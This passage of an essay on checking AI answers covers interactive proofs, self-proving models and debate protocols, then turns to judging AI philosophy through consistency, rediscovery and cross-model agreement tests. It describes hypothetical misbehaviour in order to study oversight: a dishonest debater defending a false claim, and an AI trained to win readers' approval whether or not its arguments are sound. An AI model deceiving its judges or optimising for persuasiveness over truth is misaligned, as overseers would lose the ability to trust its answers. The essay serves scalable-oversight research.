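Checking can still take a lot of computing power. When Buzzard tried to check the 13 million lines on his own computer, it ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. Other answers have no written proof short enough for any machine to read. In the 1980s, computer scientists found that a checker can sometimes check such an answer without a written proof by asking the prover unpredictable questions.

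Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls that look identical to them, and an AI says that one is red and the other green. The judge hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the AI whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the AI can always answer correctly, but otherwise it can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give the judge excellent evidence that the colours differ, even though the judge can't see the difference.

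Yudkowsky's builder might try this with two photographs of people's backs that the AI says differ only in the tail. Success would show that the photographs differ in some way the builder cannot perceive, but the AI might be detecting a speck of dust rather than a tail.

This is an interactive proof. It must be complete, meaning an honest prover with a true claim almost always succeeds, and sound, meaning no prover, however clever, is likely to succeed with a false one. The most powerful technique, the sum-check protocol of 1990, checks sums with an enormous number of terms. Suppose the AI claims to know the sum, modulo a large prime *p*, of a polynomial *g* over all 2ⁿ ways of setting its *n* variables to 0 or 1.

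1. The AI sends a polynomial *g*₁ in the first variable only, which should be the sum of *g* over all settings of the other variables.
2. The judge checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) equals the claimed total.
3. The judge picks a random number *r*₁ and asks the AI to prove that *g*₁(*r*₁) is right. This is a claim of the same kind with one variable fewer.
4. After *n* rounds no variables are left, and the judge calculates *g* at a single point.

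If the total is false, the AI has to send a false *g*₁ to pass step 2. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree on at most *d* values, so a random value will almost always leave the AI with another false claim to defend. This repeats each round until the judge's own calculation exposes the false claim. The probability that the AI goes undetected is at most *nd*/*p*. With 1,000 variables, degree 3 and a prime near 10¹⁸, that is about one in 300 trillion, even though the sum has about 10³⁰¹ terms.

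Adi Shamir soon proved that interactive proofs of this kind exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the honest prover still has to find the answer, and no AI will ever add up 10³⁰¹ terms one by one. Later protocols keep the prover's work close to that of the original calculation, which makes them practical when that calculation is feasible. Like Freivalds' test, all these proofs work only for questions in exact mathematics.

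### Models that prove their answers

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues applied this to trained networks in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). Their "self-proving" model gives an answer and then tries to convince a fixed verifier that the answer is right. The verifier is guaranteed to almost never accept a wrong answer to any question, however the model was trained. Training affects only the probability that the model convinces the verifier, which is measured on questions from a stated range.

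Researchers trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 12 and 18, the model can prove that the answer is 6 by giving the equation 6 = 18 − 12. The verifier checks the subtraction and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 12 and 18 must also divide their difference, 6, so none can be larger than 6. A model trained only to answer was right 99.8% of the time. One trained on examples of proofs could prove about 60% of its answers, and this rose to 96% when the examples included the intermediate steps. A builder might well prefer the model that proves 96% of its answers, because the verifier identifies which ones they can rely on, while the first model's rare errors look like its correct answers.

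### Debate

For questions in law or history, nobody can write the verifier. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. For example, one debater might state the result of a calculation with a million steps, and the other might dispute it. The first then states the result halfway through, and the second says which half contains the mistake. They keep halving the disputed part, and after twenty rounds the judge has only one step to check. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play, a judge with little time could settle the same vast range of problems as in Shamir's theorem.

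The assumption of perfect play does a lot of work. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano, drawing on experiments with human debaters, described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest AI argues that a huge number is prime because it has no factor in the first of a million ranges, none in the second, and so on. The honest AI has run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. So one of the million claims is false, but neither AI may be able to work out which. If the rules require the honest AI to point to the false step, it will almost certainly pick a true one and lose. (Here the judge could run the quick test too, but most subjects don't have one.)

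Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into steps, and the other, the estimator, gives each step a probability. The prover then has to pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that step. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9999% chance of containing no factor, so it no longer has to find the false claim. The prover cannot find a bad estimate to attack, because it doesn't know where the factor is either.

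The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps barely affect the conclusion. The argument about the million ranges is unstable because a single error among them overturns it. A long mathematical proof in which every step is essential is also unstable, unless the estimates are extremely accurate. A case built on many separate pieces of evidence is more likely to be stable. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't settle the empirical question of whether most true claims have stable arguments.

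Experiments with simpler debates have given encouraging but uneven results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues found a similar benefit when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When everyone had the same information, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. The models are old by now, but the difference makes sense, because a debater with the text can quote passages that the judge can check.

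A debate also needs someone to disagree. If the two AIs share a mistake about tails, neither has any reason to attack it.

### The next answer

Checking an answer can establish that it is correct, but gives little evidence about how reliably the AI reasons. If only one in a hundred of an AI's proofs is valid, there is still a 95% chance that at least one of 300 attempts will pass the checker. If the builder keeps only the proofs that pass, the AI's visible record will be perfect. The failure rate would be much more informative about the AI, but announcements of new theorems seldom include it.

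OpenAI's October release included both kinds of answer. Buzzard reports that three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. The hundreds of formal proofs released with them did not ensure that these papers were correct, even though they were in the same subject and from the same developer. The builder's question about tails is even further from the checked cases. If Lean had accepted the AI's proofs of 3,000 theorems, the builder could safely use every one of those theorems, but when deciding about tails would still have to infer from the AI's mathematical ability how well it judges human bodies.

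## What about subjects in which nobody can check the answer?

Lean can check a proof and a laboratory can check a predicted measurement, but no procedure can determine whether it is wrong to experiment on pigs, or how cautiously a civilisation should settle other planets. Philosophers have argued about some questions for centuries without agreeing on answers that an examiner could use to mark an AI's work.

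Newcomb's problem is a good example, because people disagree about it even when they accept the same facts. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in an open box. It has also put $1 million in a closed box, but only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. You may take both boxes or just the closed one. People who take only the closed box end up richer. But the predictor has already acted, so whatever is in the closed box, taking both gets you $1,000 more. Many professional philosophers would take both. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, considers this evidence that people do a lot of bad philosophy and often fail to recognise good philosophy. Philosophers who take both boxes could say the same about him. Watching people play the game would not settle the disagreement, since both sides already agree on who gets the money.

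### Training for plausibility

Wei Dai worries about what developers would reward when training an AI to do philosophy. If nobody can check the answers, the obvious choice is to reward arguments that people find convincing. But that is only a proxy for soundness, so the AI may learn to convince people whether or not its arguments are sound. He points out that people who start out confused can come to find incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the path they take. Even if an AI had learned good philosophy from the text it was first trained on, later training might replace it with whatever looks good to users.

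He would instead train the AI without aiming directly at plausibility, and find some independent reason to think it competent at philosophy. He would check whether its arguments are plausible only after that, to detect mistakes.

Experts' acceptance of an AI's argument is better evidence that the argument is sound if the AI wasn't trained to win their acceptance. Suppose expert readers accept 90% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones. If half of an AI's arguments are sound and it has never trained on the readers' verdicts, an argument they accept has a 75% chance of being sound. If there were independent grounds for thinking that 90% of its arguments are sound, the chance would be 96%. But if training has taught the AI to write arguments that readers almost always accept, sound or not, their acceptance is no evidence of soundness, and the chance stays at the original 50%.

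The independent grounds are hard to find. Wei Dai would ideally get them from metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. Mathematicians have axioms, and science has at least an idealised theory of prediction, Solomonoff induction, which favours the shortest programs that could have produced the data. He knows of nothing comparable for philosophy. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he wrote that he was making little progress alone and that almost nobody else was interested.

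One critic replied that every alternative still relies on plausibility. Imitating human philosophers, training on questions whose answers people feel sure of, and rewarding consistency all depend on somebody's sense of what a good answer looks like. That seems right, but the same readers' judgement is more informative if nobody has trained the AI to satisfy it.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) presents the view of Williamson, a former professor of logic, that philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If so, an AI that could automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too. The post nevertheless concludes that Wei Dai is more likely to be right. One commenter suggested that philosophy is distinctive in how easily people get stuck in wrong answers, because contradictions are harder to notice than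 in mathematics and there is no feedback from reality.

### Philosophers marking an AI

In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 philosophy students and scholars to mark human and AI answers for three years running. Twelve of them remained at the end. The markers chose questions they thought would best distinguish a person from an AI, and marked the answers out of five without knowing who had written them. Eleven other philosophers wrote the human answers, and an OpenAI model wrote the rest.

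| Year | Model | AI's average mark | Philosophers' average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025 the AI scored higher on every quality the markers assessed, including philosophical depth (4.1 to 3.7) and originality (3.8 to 3.6). Yet in interviews the markers said AI badly lacked both. One complained that it always answers within a given framework and never questions the framework.

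The study is small, some of the markers were undergraduates, and the human experts may not have tried very hard because they were paid only 40 yuan a year. A larger study of the same kind would still leave Wei Dai's question open, because the marks would look the same whether GPT-4.5 wrote better philosophy than the professors or had learned in training what earns high marks from philosophers.

### Knowledge without verification

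Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), which he wrote as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they can't, he thinks AIs will probably get closer to those answers than humans do.

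He points out that people know many things they cannot verify, such as that stars that have moved out of the visible universe still exist, and that the universe did not appear five minutes ago with a false history. He thinks we also know some philosophy, such as that the best outcome is not simply the one with the highest average happiness. Evolution selected people for reproducing, yet they ended up with some true philosophical beliefs. An AI that developers deliberately train to think clearly might end up with more of them.

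A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that we believe in the distant stars because of well-tested physics, according to which the edge of the visible universe depends only on how fast things recede from us and how fast information travels. This is a good objection to the star example. The moral examples support Adelstein's argument better, because it is harder to name a tested theory that explains what is wrong with maximising average happiness. However, they are also the examples a sceptic is least likely to accept as knowledge.

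Adelstein also proposes that human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whatever their conclusions, and that developers use the grades to improve the AIs. The improved AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. This requires each grader to recognise when philosophy is better than its own. He thinks people can generally do this, since it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was very good than to write as well as he did.

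The reader who objected to the example of the stars also found this far from obvious. In chess, judging whether a move is the best is as hard as finding the best move, because both require working through the possible replies. Judging an argument may be similar if its soundness depends on surviving every objection. Mistakes could also accumulate on the ladder. If each generation had a 5% chance of adopting a persuasive error that no later generation noticed, the chance of at least one such error after ten generations would be about 40%.

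The plan Adelstein finds most promising comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would build several very capable AIs that follow different rules of reasoning, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would see which AIs did best at mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask those AIs about philosophy. This assumes that AIs that reason well about checkable subjects will also reason well about philosophy. Two AIs that differed only in how far they trusted moral intuitions could get identical scores, so developers would have no reason to prefer either. Adelstein concedes that getting ethics right may require starting with the right intuitions, and that careful reasoning might only make mistaken beliefs more consistent.

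Comments on Adelstein's article suggest two amendments. The first is to also test the AIs on unverifiable questions whose answers we are confident of. That would expose an AI that judged it acceptable to torture people for fun, but it would miss any error that the examiners share. Adelstein himself mentions logical positivism, the view that a statement is meaningless unless it is true by definition or could be verified by observation. Serious philosophers who once held this view would have marked an AI wrong for saying that moral claims can be true.

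The other amendment is to ask whether the AI's rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves, which examiners can sometimes judge without knowing the answer. When Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended research, one agent tried a few internal signals from a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer could see that this was a bad inference without knowing whether a useful signal existed. Examiners would still miss a bad starting assumption that they also find natural, and the method works only if they can see how the AI really reached its conclusion.

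Adelstein hopes that AIs will find the right answers to moral questions, but he allows that there may be none. In that case, he says, AIs could work out a compromise among reasonable moral theories. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, also suggests that some questions, especially in ethics, may have no right answer. On those questions, an AI needs to extend our concepts to new cases in ways that we would endorse on reflection. He expects advanced AIs to be capable of this and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. Asking us may not help. For example, an AI unsure whether some form of persuasion counts as manipulation might know that we would say yes to one wording of the question and no to another.

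### Answers that arrive later

Long-range strategy is easier to test than ethics, because some of its predictions eventually come true or fail. Instead of waiting fifty years, examiners can grade shorter-range forecasts or old ones, as Carlsmith notes. This would expose an AI that is overconfident or poorly understands how governments behave, but it would miss mistakes about unprecedented situations, which are common in long-range strategy. Carlsmith thinks there is never such feedback in ethics, because a later consensus can be as wrong as an earlier one.

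Philosophical questions that people have settled are also a biased sample, because a question tends to move into another field once somebody finds a reliable way to answer it, as happened with much of physics. An AI could do well on the settled questions and badly on the ones that are still part of philosophy.

Examiners can also ask a question whose answer they know but have kept out of the AI's training data. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a justified true belief need not be knowledge. For example, someone might read the correct time from a clock that stopped twelve hours earlier. They have a good reason for their belief, but it is true only by luck. Examiners could ask an AI trained only on text from before 1930 what is wrong with defining knowledge as justified true belief, and they would recognise a good answer at once.

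Such AIs already exist. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text published before 1930. Telling a modern model to forget everything later is unreliable. Talkie's makers also had to avoid using modern AI to read the scanned pages, because it can insert present-day facts into old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models generally predicted descriptions of events after their cutoff dates less well, as expected if they hadn't learned about those events.

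Rediscovery tests would expose an AI that can only repeat or rearrange what it has read. But examiners can only withhold what somebody has already discovered, so these tests cannot reveal a mistake that people are still making. A failure by Talkie would also be weak evidence about a much larger AI.

### Consistent answers

Examiners can also look for contradictions in an AI's moral judgements. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks models which of two acts is morally worse, and presents each pair in both orders in case the model tends to pick whichever comes first. A model that rates lying as worse than stealing, and stealing as worse than breaking a promise, should also rate lying as worse than breaking a promise. Three such choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are circular, so a model that chose at random would contradict itself a quarter of the time. But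 a consistent ranking stays consistent when reversed, so a model could get full marks while rating a white lie as worse than murder.

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether models can apply one ethical theory consistently. They gave three small open models three versions of each moral scenario, translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. Between almost none and 78% of the pairs contradicted each other, depending on the theory and the scenario. Some of these contradictions may be reasonable, since the versions emphasised slightly different moral conflicts. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) gave leading models 27 trolley problems, dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save others, under ten ethical framings. A model that changes its answer in this test when told to adopt a different doctrine is following the prompt.

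A newer model can be less consistent than an older one. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* measures how consistently models answer political survey questions when the wording changes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o averaged 0.96, while the more recent GPT-5.4 averaged 0.80, and 0.55 when the prompt had it answer as a language model.

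Models can also be too uniform. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored the level of moral reasoning in models' answers to six dilemmas. Every model scored above 0.90 on a measure of consistency where 1 means complete uniformity, while people typically score well below 0.60. The paper interprets this as a lack of sensitivity to context. The result is compatible with the contradictions Nokhiz and colleagues found, because a model can use the same style of argument every time and still reach conflicting conclusions.

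Some evidence links steadiness to better answers. In a pilot study of six OpenAI models on 300 scenarios, *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were 2 percentage points more accurate when they kept to a stable ethical framework, with a 6.7-point difference for GPT-5. This is only a correlation, and somebody had to decide which moral answers counted as accurate.

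A consistency test also loses value if developers train on it. Gorbett and colleagues found that when two models both accepted a false statement in their written answers, both also contradicted themselves in 30 to 78% of cases. But they point out that a system trained to answer opposite statements consistently will rarely contradict itself, so the test will miss nearly all of the system's remaining errors.

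### Agreement between systems

Adelstein would also check whether different AIs reach the same answer, and trust them most on questions where they do. This would catch a flaw that only one of them has, but models often share mistakes, and in philosophy they may all be repeating the same authors. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared AI personas with 535 physicists and philosophers on 30 statements about whether scientific theories describe reality, and found that AI can imitate the spread of human views. When two AIs trained on human opinion agree, we may learn little more than we would from a survey of people.

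Whether agreement between two AIs is evidence of good reasoning also depends on what they agree about. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures how similar two AIs are by how often they give the same answers to questions like Newcomb's problem. Random answers would match about 34% of the time. Some of the questions test ability, such as whether someone about to play a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should buy a sleep mask. Others test attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy of yourself. Two AIs that agree about the mask may both have reasoned well, but two that agree about the copy may only have had similar training. Agreement would be stronger evidence if one model had been trained only on old books and the other only on recent ones, although the people who wrote the recent ones had read the old ones.

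### Testing the claim about tails

The 2009 claim that people have tails is about anatomy, but it belongs with these questions because no human could check it. Waiting won't help if people are permanently blind to the answer, and a second AI might have the same flaw as the first.

A rediscovery test looks more promising. The builder could train another copy of the AI on text with every mention of anosognosia removed, show it the records of stroke patients, and see whether it works out that some of them cannot recognise their own paralysis. The records should include patients who describe their bodies accurately, since otherwise an AI that diagnosed every patient would pass. Suppose the copy detected nine in ten real cases and wrongly diagnosed one accurate patient in 100. If the AI's claim about tails were equally trustworthy, the claim would multiply the odds by 90, raising a one-in-a-million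 chance to about one in 11,000. The test would miss a flaw that affects only judgements about blindness shared by everyone, because the builder knows of no such blindness to remove from the training text.

If an AI claimed that humans have tails, a consistency test could check whether the claim came from a bias about people. The builder could mix the AI's measurements of humans and other animals, without labels, and ask it which animals have tails. If the AI no longer said the humans had tails, its original claim probably came from something it believes about people, not from the measurements. If it still said they had tails, the builder could rule out that bias, but the cameras might be faulty, or the AI might misread every body of that shape.
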